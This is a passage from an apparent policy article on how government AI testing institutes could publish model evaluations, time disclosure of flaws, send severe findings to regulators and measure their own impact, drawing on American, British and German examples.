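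Freedom to publish most directly addresses the problem in the American record. The Associated Press article compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. Anyone who looks for a car's results can see if they are missing. An AI institute could get some of the same benefit by regularly listing every model it has tested, American or Chinese, even when it has to keep the results secret for a while.

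Some secrecy is legitimate, because if the centre had published the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them, it would have helped criminals. A workable rule might give a developer a fixed time to repair a fault and then let the institute publish unless an official gave a written security reason for waiting. For results that must stay confidential, Wählisch suggests publishing totals and anonymous case studies.

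Developers might respond by sharing less. British experience suggests that moderate openness does not drive them away. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* defends publication as a way to build trust and inform the companies. But the Frontier AI Trends Report mostly combines results from many models, which a company may tolerate more easily than a detailed account of its newest product's failures a week before launch.

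A fixed route from findings to action matters most when a developer and the testers disagree. The institute could send a severe finding to a named regulator, who would have to reply by a set date and explain any decision not to act. To avoid discouraging companies from sharing models, it would make sense to limit this route to the most serious findings and keep routine results between the institute and the developer.

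Wählisch would also judge Germany's institute by whether, after its tests, a company altered a model, an authority prevented an incident, operators of critical infrastructure improved their defences or others adopted the institute's tools. An institute with an economic task could use the same measures and report its work on AI adoption separately. Otherwise it could present its promotion of AI as progress on safety.
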